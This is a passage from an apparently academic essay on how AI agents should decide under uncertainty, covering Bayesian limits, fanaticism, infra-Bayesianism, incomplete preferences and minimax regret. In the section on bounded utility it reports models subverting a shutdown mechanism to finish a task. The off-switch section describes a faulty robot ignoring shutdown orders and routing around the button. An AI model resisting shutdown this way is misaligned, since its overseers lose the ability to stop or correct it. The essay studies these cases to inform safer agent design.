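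The ratio rule doesn't determine the 20%. It can also mislead if the discovery brings other information. An engineer who learns about the invoices from a report showing that updates often fail should also assign lower odds to success, though a defender of the rule could treat that as a separate, ordinary revision of beliefs. The larger problem is that the rule describes beliefs after the discovery, but the agent has to act before it.

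A Bayesian can reply by including a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", in the calculation from the start and giving it a utility, as Karni and Vierø do in their later model. But that utility is the number the agent was missing. As with the old program, the agent can work out how bad unlisted consequences would have to be on average for the restart to be the better choice, but not whether they are that bad.

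DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that any precise utility for a catch-all is arbitrary, because there is no reason to pick one figure over many others. The argument is about altruists who want to judge an action by its total effects on everyone who will ever live, but parts of it apply to AI agents. DiGiovanni also rejects critics' claim, similar to Liu's, that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because each new discovery should change what we expect of the remaining surprises, which would upset the balance. For example, an agent that finds one forgotten program reading a setting should suspect that there are others.

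Other critics say unawareness is no worse than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and still have to make trade-offs. DiGiovanni argues that the two differ because people who are merely uncertain can specify the outcomes they are trading off.

This answer is more convincing for the far future than for a server. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement about things they haven't thought of when they understand the mechanisms well and have judged similar cases successfully before. Suppose a company has records of 10,000 changes to settings, and 50 of them caused a fault that nobody had listed, at an average cost of $8,000. Surprises then cost an average of $40 per change, and the company can include that figure in a normal expected-utility calculation without being able to describe the next surprise. An incomplete list is therefore a problem with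 the inputs. The records are less useful if the next change is unlike the earlier ones, or if the worst surprises are too rare to have happened yet.

### One probability for each outcome

The best-known case against precise probabilities uses an urn that Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A chooser considers four bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

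| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Preferring A to B implies that they think red is more likely than black, but preferring D to C implies the reverse, because yellow pays the same in C and D. No single probability for black fits both choices, however much the chooser values $100. But both choices make sense for someone who considers every possible mixture and judges each bet by its worst case. The worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D.

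A strict Bayesian regards this pair of choices as a mistake. Nobody has any reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones, so black should get a probability of one third, and the chooser should be indifferent within each pair. If the chooser may pick the colour, a coin can even remove the ambiguity. Suppose the urn holds b black balls, and the chooser bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails. The chance of winning is

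½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3,

whatever b is. This is a good reply for urns. An agent about to change a setting can't toss a coin to decide which result will count as harm, so it can't average the ambiguity away.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that beliefs should be justified as well as consistent. In their view, if the evidence doesn't support any particular set of probabilities, it can be more rational to admit this than to adopt one anyway.

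Ellsberg's urn at least has a symmetry that justifies treating black and yellow alike, but the old program on the server has none. Assigning equal probabilities there gives a result that depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "breaks something" and "breaks nothing", the chance of damage is one half. If they are "breaks the billing", "breaks the backups" and "breaks nothing", it is two thirds.

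*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent facing a choice of this kind between two actions. The first succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process resets both probabilities each time, so past results don't help predict the next one. A Bayesian agent has to add a prior to these ranges before it can act, whereas an agent that compares worst cases can choose the second action without one.

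As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the second action too. If the second range is wider, say from 0.2 to 0.95, the Bayesian still chooses the second action, because its average is 0.575 against 0.5 for the first, but an agent using the worst-case rule chooses the first.

The principle fails here if it is reasonable to choose A and D in Ellsberg's bets, because expected utility rules out that pattern of choice whatever prior the agent has. If choosing A and D is a mistake, the agent lacks only a prior.

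### A known and finite utility for each outcome

In an expected-utility sum, an outcome with probability ε outweighs a sure value v when its utility exceeds v/ε. If utility has no upper limit, then for any ε, however small, some outcome has enough utility to do this.

Losses work the same way. Suppose someone suggests to the server agent that changing the setting could set off a chain of failures costing $10 trillion. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected cost is $10,000, and the agent should pay $2,000 for the restart. If the chance is one in ten billion, the expected cost is $1,000, and it should change the setting. The decision depends almost entirely on which probability is right, and nobody could determine that by studying the server.

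*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) discusses a more extreme case called Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the general view that, for any sure value and any tiny probability, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the sure value.

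Fanaticism is the view that any sure prize is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough one, however tiny the chance. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Suppose each trade in a series multiplies the prize by ten and the probability of winning it by 0.99. Each trade looks attractive. After 2,300 of them, the probability is below one in ten billion, yet an agent with transitive preferences who accepts every trade must prefer the final gamble to the sure prize at the start. To reject fanaticism and keep transitive preferences, the agent must refuse at least one trade, although it looks as good as the others.

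The standard Bayesian reply is to bound the utility function. If no loss can count for more than $1 billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster adds at most $1 to the expected cost, and the agent can ignore it. But the agent then treats a $1 billion disaster and a $10 trillion disaster as equally bad, so it won't pay anything extra to prevent the larger one.

Wilkinson also objects that if utility flattens out as the total value in the world grows, the right choice today can depend on value that no present choice can affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Others propose ignoring probabilities below some threshold. In either case, the designer has to choose a limit, and that limit may determine the decision.

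The expected value can also fail to exist. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value would be 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in this order, the terms come to about 0.69. In a different order, they can come to any number, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence about humanity's future plausibly supports a similar distribution. If so, a theory that judges options only by their expected total value can't rank any real option above another.

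Some designers want agents to value one goal infinitely more than others. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) cite an experiment in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If evading shutdown has higher expected utility than complying, the standard theory requires an agent to evade it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should take strict priority over every other goal. An agent with this priority violates the continuity condition, because no amount of success at a task can make up for disobeying.

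Strict priority leads to its own form of fanaticism. If an otherwise harmless action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of interfering with shutdown, and doing nothing has no chance of it, the agent has to do nothing, whatever the action would achieve. To be useful, the agent would have to treat such small chances as zero.

When utility is unbounded, a tiny chance of a huge gain or loss can determine an expected-utility agent's choice, even if every probability and value is correct. More accurate estimates therefore can't fully solve this problem, known as fanaticism. A bounded utility function avoids it, so the fault lies in combining expected-utility maximization with unbounded utility. Real agents may also have inaccurate estimates, since a probability estimated at one in a billion can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

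### The true world among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent learns by shifting probability towards the hypotheses that best predict what it sees. This can work well if one of its hypotheses is true. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that, in that case, uncertainty can even make an agent willing to let people switch it off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait, which lets the human switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks that U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the human knows U and decides rationally, the human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is 6 more than acting at once.

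In general, with a rational human, waiting beats the robot's next best option by the smaller of two amounts:

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0).

The first is the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good (7 in the example), and the second is the expected harm from the cases where it is bad (6 in the example). The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

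The result depends on the human's competence and the robot's uncertainty. If the human in the example approved or stopped the action at random, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that was certain U was 10 would lose by waiting if the human ever made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that not deferring is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon found a similar result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) for a robot that learns a person's utilities from their choices. If the person sometimes chooses badly, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

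In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot has to learn what a human wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that such a robot can ignore a shutdown order when the truth is missing from its hypotheses. In one example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human orders.

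In 5% of all cases, the robot has the fault and θ is 1. The true payoff is then −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected total. Even if every other case had the maximum payoff of 2, the expected total would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no instructions from the human can make the robot worth using. The faulty robot has the uncertainty about θ recommended in the off-switch argument, but none of its hypotheses allows for a wrong sign in its own formula, so its calculations give it no reason to defer.

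Carey argues that a robot given a hypothesis about wrong signs, as a Bayesian might suggest, would also need one for everything else that could matter, and that reasoning over all of them is intractable. Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order works better in this game. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty robot will take any route it can find that avoids the point where the button works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

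An agent can also predict badly because the right hypothesis is missing from the ones it considers. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of an agent watching coin flips that follow a pattern of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and after h heads in n flips it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). After 31 flips, 21 of them heads, that probability is 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails, and the agent keeps expecting heads for the first 11 of them. In the following run, it makes the opposite mistake for about twice as long. More data never fixes this, because the pattern isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

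The real world is far too complicated for any agent to include an exact description of it, so adding the pattern is not a general remedy. The agent is also part of the world, so a complete description would have to include the agent and everything it computes.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of the research programme of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, tries to work without a complete description. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions. A set might say that a machine follows known odds while leaving open how the people around it will behave. In the simplest version, the value of a policy under a set Ψ is its expected reward f under the least favourable distribution μ in the set:

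E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], taken over all μ in Ψ.

The agent chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bet against an opponent who is very good at prediction. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The opponent picks one, and the agent can bet on the answer to that question, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes the choice of question is unrelated to their own errors expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But the opponent foresees the Bayesian's answers and picks a question they will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian wins only if they would be right on both questions, which has a probability of one quarter, so they lose 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set includes such an opponent refuses the bet.

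A Bayesian would also refuse if it suspected the opponent, and a practical test by Aryal and colleagues suggests that a Bayesian's performance depends heavily on such suspicions. They built an infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices between two actions. In safe worlds, the action that succeeds more often is better. In risky worlds, that action also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for both kinds of world. The table gives the median performance regret of the agents that always chose the action they currently rated highest.

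| Worlds | Agent | Median performance regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian agent with a bad prior ran into, but it did no better than the Bayesian with a good prior, and its caution hurt its performance in mostly safe worlds. The test also provides little evidence about missing hypotheses, because even the worst Bayesian agent included the risky world among its hypotheses but gave it too little weight.

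*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) provides theoretical support for agents that learn from sets of distributions. It measures performance regret, the shortfall from the best reward that an agent who knew the correct set could have guaranteed. For tasks with a limited number of states and actions, it proves that the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts lead to about ten times the shortfall, compared with about 22 times under the best earlier bound. The method isn't computationally efficient, so the result shows that such learning is possible but doesn't yet give engineers a practical way to do it.

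An infra-Bayesian agent still needs a set that is correct about the world, although a rough description can be correct where a detailed one would be wrong. It also needs the right reward function. If Carey's programmer had given such an agent a reward function with the wrong sign, it would have guarded against the worst case as judged by the wrong goal. A Bayesian agent with the true world in its prior can learn what it needs, so omitting the true world is an input failure by the test of supplying the missing input. But nobody can supply this input in full, so a designer has to plan for its absence.

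### A ranking of every pair of options

An agent that assigns a single probability and a single utility to each outcome can rank all its options, but if it uses ranges instead, it may be unable to rank some of them, such as the restart and changing the setting.

This is different from finding the options equally good. If they were equally good, cutting the price of the restart from $2,000 to $1,900 would make the restart the better option. Here the cut doesn't decide between them, because $1,900 is still well inside the range of expected costs for changing the setting.

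In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness about consequences. In simple cases, an action could have many remote effects, but there is no more reason to expect them from one option than from the other. An agent choosing which of two identical servers to restart first can therefore treat the remote effects as equal. In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, installing a security update today closes a gap that attackers might use but may also disrupt programs that nobody remembers, and an agent would be guessing if it assumed that these effects cancel out.

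Under DiGiovanni's rule for such cases, one option is better than another only if it is better under every plausible way of making the estimates precise. Two options can therefore be comparable even when their ranges of expected cost overlap. Suppose two repairs both set off the old program on 3% of days, with unknown damage D, and otherwise cost $1,000 and $1,500. Their expected costs are 1,000 + 0.03D and 1,500 + 0.03D. Both ranges are enormous and overlap almost completely, but the first repair is cheaper for every value of D.

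Critics reply that people always have to choose something, so no two options are incomparable. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't create a reason for choosing one option over the other. The philosopher Caspar Hare raises a better objection. Suppose A and B are incomparable prizes. A coin toss decides which goes into the left box and which into the right, and then somebody adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally likely to contain either prize, so the left one seems better. But a chooser who looked inside would have no preference, because a dollar isn't enough to make incomparable prizes comparable. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has to either forgo the extra dollar or reject the idea that it should defer to what it would think if it knew more.

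DiGiovanni responds that such principles don't show which option has better expected consequences. That is true, but an agent still needs to pick a box, and taking the dollar seems sensible.

Training can also build false comparisons into an agent. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues show that this makes people look less rational than they are. Someone who has to choose between incomparable answers may pick at random, and so choose differently the next time. A model that assumes complete preferences will count the change as a mistake. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to a human who seems to make mistakes, so forcing people to choose could weaken an agent's incentive to accept human control.

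In the server case, learning the true value of D would make the comparison possible again, so the failure comes from a missing input. But if a company has no settled view on how much of its customers' privacy an extra hour of service is worth, no fact about the server will supply one. The expected-utility principle then fails because one of its conditions is completeness, which requires a ranking the company doesn't have.

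### Savage's omelet

In *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) claim that regret theory can handle another situation that expected utility can't, based on an example of Savage's. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check. Throwing it away is the only option that leaves the cook not knowing whether the egg was good.

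Suppose a six-egg omelet is worth 6, a five-egg omelet is worth 5, and five spoiled eggs are worth −5. Wasting a good egg subtracts 2, and the sixth egg is rotten with probability p. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan argue that the expected utility of throwing the egg away should not include the loss of 2, because the cook never experiences it. But leaving it out removes the waste from the problem.

Their regret rule includes it on one side only. A cook who breaks the egg into the bowl finds out what it was like, and so knows what throwing it away would have meant. With a linear regret function, the regret of having used the bowl is

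p × (5 − (−5)) + (1 − p) × (5 − 2 − 6) = 10p − 3(1 − p).

A cook who throws the egg away doesn't find out, so the 2 is missing from the regret of having done that:

p × (−5 − 5) + (1 − p) × (6 − 5) = −10p + (1 − p).

The cook should use the bowl if the first amount is smaller, which is the case when p is below one sixth.

| Rule | Use the bowl if the chance of a rotten egg is below |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, waste always counts | 23.1% |
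| Regret rule | 16.7% |
| Expected utility, waste counts only if the cook learns of it | 9.1% |

Expected utility theory can handle the omelet once the cook decides what matters. If wasting food is bad in itself, discarding a good egg is a loss even if no one learns it was good, so the full 2 belongs in the sum. If waste matters only because it is unpleasant to know about, throwing the egg away unopened causes no unpleasantness, and the 2 should be left out. The theory works whether utility depends on the state of the world or on what the chooser learns about it.

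With a linear regret function, the regret rule should agree with expected utility, and it does if the 2 appears in both calculations or in neither. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan include it in only one, so exactly half of it remains in the final comparison. The regret rule therefore doesn't offer a third view of what matters. A cook might feel relief that the egg was good and hadn't gone to waste, but that feeling would be part of the outcome of using the bowl, and expected utility could include it there.

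For an AI agent, the choice between the two kinds of utility matters more than the choice between the two theories. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and finds a file that it hasn't read. If its utility depends on what it learns, deleting the file unread never lowers its utility, but reading it first might reveal that it was valuable, so the agent does best by not looking. If its utility depends on the state of the world, deleting a valuable file is a loss even if nobody ever notices, so the agent has a reason to check. Breaking the egg into Savage's saucer is the same kind of check. If washing the saucer lowers utility by 0.5, checking the egg is the best of the three options for any chance of rottenness between 5% and 50%, whether or not unseen waste counts.

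## Minimax regret: comparing options without probabilities

Regret theory weights each state by its probability, so an agent that doesn't know the probabilities can't use it. An older rule, which economists now call minimax regret, doesn't need them. Savage (1951) presented it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, three decades before Loomes and Sugden's work on regret theory, and the economist Jürg Niehans had also proposed it. Under this rule, an option's regret in a given state is how much less utility it yields than the best option available in that state. The chooser doesn't have to feel anything, so the rule can apply to a machine as easily as to a person.

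### From payoffs to shortfalls

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) illustrates the rule with a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet. According to its map, the stairs are either ten feet high, in which case the fall broke one cupcake, or fifteen feet high, in which case it broke ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check, which reduces the payoff by 4,999 but lets it then make the right choice.

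| Action | Payoff if one is broken | Payoff if ten are broken | Shortfall if one is broken | Shortfall if ten are broken | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot first finds the best payoff in each state, which is 10,000 if one cupcake is broken and 0 if ten are. It then subtracts each action's payoff from the best payoff in the same state to get that action's shortfall. Finally, it picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest, which here is checking.

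Under maximin, the rule that picks the option with the best worst outcome, the robot goes back for new cupcakes, because going back can't yield less than 0 and the other actions can. The rule doesn't account for the 10,000 that the robot would lose by going back when only one cupcake was broken. A robot that maximizes expected utility would go back if it put the probability of a single broken cupcake below 49.99%, check if it put it between 49.99% and 50.01%, and continue if it put it higher.

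If the robot knew the probabilities and minimised its average shortfall, it would be maximising expected utility, as with performance regret. Minimax regret differs only in minimising the largest shortfall instead of the average, which puts even more weight on large shortfalls than the convex Q of regret theory does.

### Conditions that no rule can meet together

In 1954, the mathematician John Milnor listed ten conditions that a rule for choosing without probabilities might satisfy, and proved that no rule satisfies all ten. Three of the conditions distinguish the best-known rules from one another.

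One is that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state shouldn't change the choice, which maximin violates. Suppose the ten-foot stairs belong to a client who will never pay an old bill of 30,000, whatever the robot does. The payoffs in that state fall to −20,000 for continuing, −30,000 for going back and −24,999 for checking, so a maximin robot now continues. The shortfalls haven't changed, so a minimax-regret robot still checks. For the same reason, moving the zero point can't change a minimax-regret choice, though it can change the choice in Liu's model.

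Listing the same state twice shouldn't change the choice either. A rule that gives every listed state equal probability violates this condition, as the server example showed. Maximin and minimax regret both satisfy it, since a second copy of a state can't change an option's worst payoff or its largest shortfall.

Minimax regret violates a different condition, that adding an option shouldn't change how the existing ones rank. A new option can raise the best payoff in some state, which increases every other option's shortfall in that state.

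Halpern and Leung credit the economists Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye with axioms for a version of minimax regret that allows for partial knowledge of the probabilities. Stoye found that the axiom favouring minimax regret over maximin is independence, one of the four conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Mixing every option with the same gamble shrinks all the payoffs by the same factor and adds the same amount to every option's payoff in a given state. That addition can change which option maximin selects, as the unpaid bill did.

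### Letting a coin decide

Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one either gains 10 or loses L. The most an agent can regret the safe action is 10, when the risky one would have succeeded. The most it can regret the risky action is L, when that action fails. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret therefore chooses the safe action whenever L is greater than 10. An expected-utility agent that considered success and failure equally likely would do the same, so in this simple case a critic could fairly say that the rule implicitly relies on a probability of one half.

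The answer changes if the agent may randomise, for example by tossing a weighted coin. Let q be the probability with which it takes the risky action. Its expected shortfall is 10(1 − q) if the action would succeed and qL if it would fail. Raising q reduces the first amount and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

10(1 − q) = qL, which gives q = 10/(10 + L).

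| Possible loss L | Choice without a coin | Chance of the risky action with a coin | Largest expected shortfall with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Risky | 67% | 3.3 |
| 10 | Either | 50% | 5 |
| 90 | Safe | 10% | 9 |
| 990 | Safe | 1% | 9.9 |

There is a good argument for allowing the coin. Suppose checking the cupcakes reduced the payoff by 8,000 instead of 4,999. A robot without a coin would still check, because checking would have a maximum regret of 8,000, compared with 10,000 for continuing or going back. But tossing a fair coin between continuing and going back has an expected payoff of 5,000 if one cupcake is broken and −5,000 if ten are. Checking yields 2,000 and −8,000, so the coin is better by 3,000 in both states.

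The argument is much weaker when the loss is irreversible. At L = 90, the agent takes the risky action one time in ten. That is easy to accept if the agent is changing 100 machines and can try the change on ten of them. A failure then does a tenth of the damage, and the agent can stop after the first machine breaks. But if the action might destroy a company's only copy of its records, the agent must either take it or not. If the random draw selects the risky action, the agent still knows no more about the danger than it did before the draw.

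A defender could reply that L is a utility, so the 90 should already reflect that the loss is irreversible. If so, a 10% chance of losing 90 is no worse than a sure loss of 9, and an agent that refuses every such risk gives up 10 whenever the action would have been harmless. The reply is consistent, but it judges the coin by expected utility and relies on someone having correctly valued a loss that has never happened. The risk also grows with repetition, since an agent that faces 20 such choices has an 88% chance of taking the risky action at least once.

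The benefit of the coin also shrinks as the possible loss L grows. Without the coin, the largest shortfall is 10 for any L above 10. The coin reduces this by 100/(10 + L), which is 1 when L is 90 and 0.1 when L is 990. A designer who forbids randomising over actions that can't be undone therefore gives up very little by the rule's own standard, which seems a good enough reason to forbid it.

Squaring the regret before averaging it is a less drastic remedy. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) applies this idea to a planner who must divide a population between two treatments using uninformative data. Under ordinary regret, all rules that treat half the population on average are equally good, including one that treats everybody or nobody depending on noise in the data. With squared regret, the best rule is to treat exactly half. If the agent in the coin example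 similarly squared its shortfalls, q would fall from 10% to about 1.2% at L = 90.

### Why the loss needs a limit

The rule requires L but not the probability of failure. If nobody can put a limit on L, the risky action's largest shortfall is infinite, and the agent chooses the safe action whether the possible gain is 10 or 10 million. If the safe action could also do unlimited damage, as waiting sometimes can, both shortfalls may be infinite, in which case the rule cannot rank the two actions. Gains also need a limit. Halpern and Leung assume that utilities are bounded from above, because otherwise an option could fall infinitely far short of the best one.

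Minimax regret can settle some choices that expected utility can't, because it needs only rough limits on the damage. The server agent's range for the damage D, from nothing to $10 million, was too wide to settle the choice by expected cost, but minimax regret uses only the two ends. Restarting the machine has a maximum regret of $2,000, which occurs if the old program does no damage. Changing the setting, which the old program reads on 3% of days, has a maximum regret of 0.03 × 10,000,000 − 2,000 = $298,000 in expected cost. The agent therefore restarts the machine, since that option has the smaller maximum regret.

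The $10 million limit on D was only a guess, though, and the agent would change the setting if the limit were below about $133,000. Anyone who applies the rule this way has to justify the limit, and it is hard to justify any particular number for the worst damage an unfamiliar program could do.

An unlisted outcome is a harder problem than an uncertain limit. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the set of states in decision theory as a list of "known unknowns". Minimax regret therefore works without probabilities, but only for outcomes that somebody has listed. If nobody has thought of corrupted invoices, the calculation of the update's largest shortfall leaves them out.

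### Choosing treatments from incomplete data

The economist Manski has spent decades on a problem in which the limits come from data instead of guesswork. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 80% of past patients, of whom 40% recovered, and treatment B to the other 20%, of whom 70% recovered. The recovery rate on B may have been higher because doctors gave it to healthier patients. Nobody observed how the patients on A would have done on B, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Economists say that such data only partially identify a treatment's effect, meaning that they narrow it to a range.

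If everyone had received A, the 80 out of every 100 patients who did receive it would have contributed 80 × 0.4 = 32 recoveries. Anywhere from none to all of the other 20 might have recovered, so A's recovery rate is between 32% and 52%. By the same reasoning, B's is between 14% and 94%. These limits exist only because a recovery rate can't go below 0 or above 100%. Manski points out that if outcomes had no bounds, we could learn nothing about the average effect from the data alone.

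L and U are the lower and upper limits of each treatment's range. Giving everyone A falls short of the better treatment by at most U_B − L_A = 94 − 32 = 62 recoveries per hundred. Giving everyone B falls short by at most U_A − L_B = 52 − 14 = 38. Minimax regret therefore selects B, while maximin selects A because 32 is more than 14. When everyone has to get the same treatment, minimax regret selects the one whose range has the higher midpoint, here B at 54% against A at 42%.

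If the planner can divide the patients, minimax regret assigns to B the fraction

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)],

which is 62% in the example. The largest shortfall then falls from 38 recoveries per hundred to about 24. The formula for the coin is a special case, in which A always pays 0 and B pays between −L and 10. But dividing a population is easier to justify than tossing a coin over one irreversible act. No single mistake reaches everyone, and the planner can compare the two groups afterwards.

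Planners can narrow the ranges by assuming more. In another of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put a treatment's survival rate between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If the three have similar patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. If their patients differ, that range may be wrong. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

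Minimax regret also applies to errors in learning from samples. Regret in a given state is the probability of choosing the wrong option multiplied by the loss from doing so. Medical researchers usually fix the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5% and the chance of wrongly rejecting one at 10% to 20%, regardless of how much harm each mistake does. Under minimax regret, an agent that loses 90 by wrongly acting and 10 by wrongly holding back would treat a 1% chance of the first mistake as equal to a 9% chance of the second.

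When effects are only partially identified, maximin may prevent an agent from learning at all. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a policy maker who has noisy estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide whether to adopt it at home. In a broad class of such problems, a maximin policy maker keeps the status quo whatever the estimates are. Minimax regret does use the data, but when the data leave a wide enough range of possible effects, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them sometimes randomise.

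Montiel Olea and colleagues acknowledge that governments may find it difficult to randomise their policies, so they identify the minimax-regret rule that randomises least often. In the example of the other countries, if the range is wide enough, this rule randomises only when the estimated limits include both benefit and harm. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) reports that, for choosers with several possible priors, randomising can be optimal whether they assess their options before or after seeing the data, but the two assessments generally lead to different choices.

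### Weighted regret

An agent often knows something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. Halpern and Leung represent this knowledge by a set of probability distributions and give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1. The agent calculates an option's expected shortfall under each distribution, multiplies it by the weight, and takes the largest result. It then picks the option for which this number is smallest:

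regret(f) = max of α × E_P[shortfall of f], taken over all distributions P in the set, where α is the weight of P.

If the set contains a single distribution, the agent maximises expected utility. If the set contains every possible distribution and all the weights are 1, the agent follows ordinary minimax regret. Other sets and weights produce rules between these two.

The robot can learn by updating the weights. Suppose a passer-by looks into the container and truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are good. The chance of this is 90% if one of the 1,000 cupcakes is broken but about 35% if ten are. Halpern and Leung divide each likelihood by the largest one, so if both hypotheses started with a weight of 1, the weights are now 1 and about 0.39. The weighted shortfall of continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900. Checking still has a weighted shortfall of 4,999, so the robot now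 continues.

Without weights, the passer-by's report would make no difference. Each hypothesis already fixes the number of broken cupcakes, and the report rules out neither hypothesis, so the robot would still check, even if the passer-by had found the first 990 cupcakes intact. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a similar problem with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 25% and 75%. If the agent updates each possible distribution separately but leaves the weights alone, its beliefs about the next toss are the same after 100 tosses as before the first.

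If the observations come from a stable process, the weights gradually concentrate on the distribution closest to the truth, and the agent begins to behave like an expected-utility maximiser. But Halpern and Leung note that their way of updating is inappropriate if the process keeps changing, as when each toss uses a coin with a different bias. An agent on a network whose software changes every week may face this problem. Someone also has to choose the starting weights, and this version of the rule, like the others, needs a payoff for every outcome.

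### Training against the largest regret

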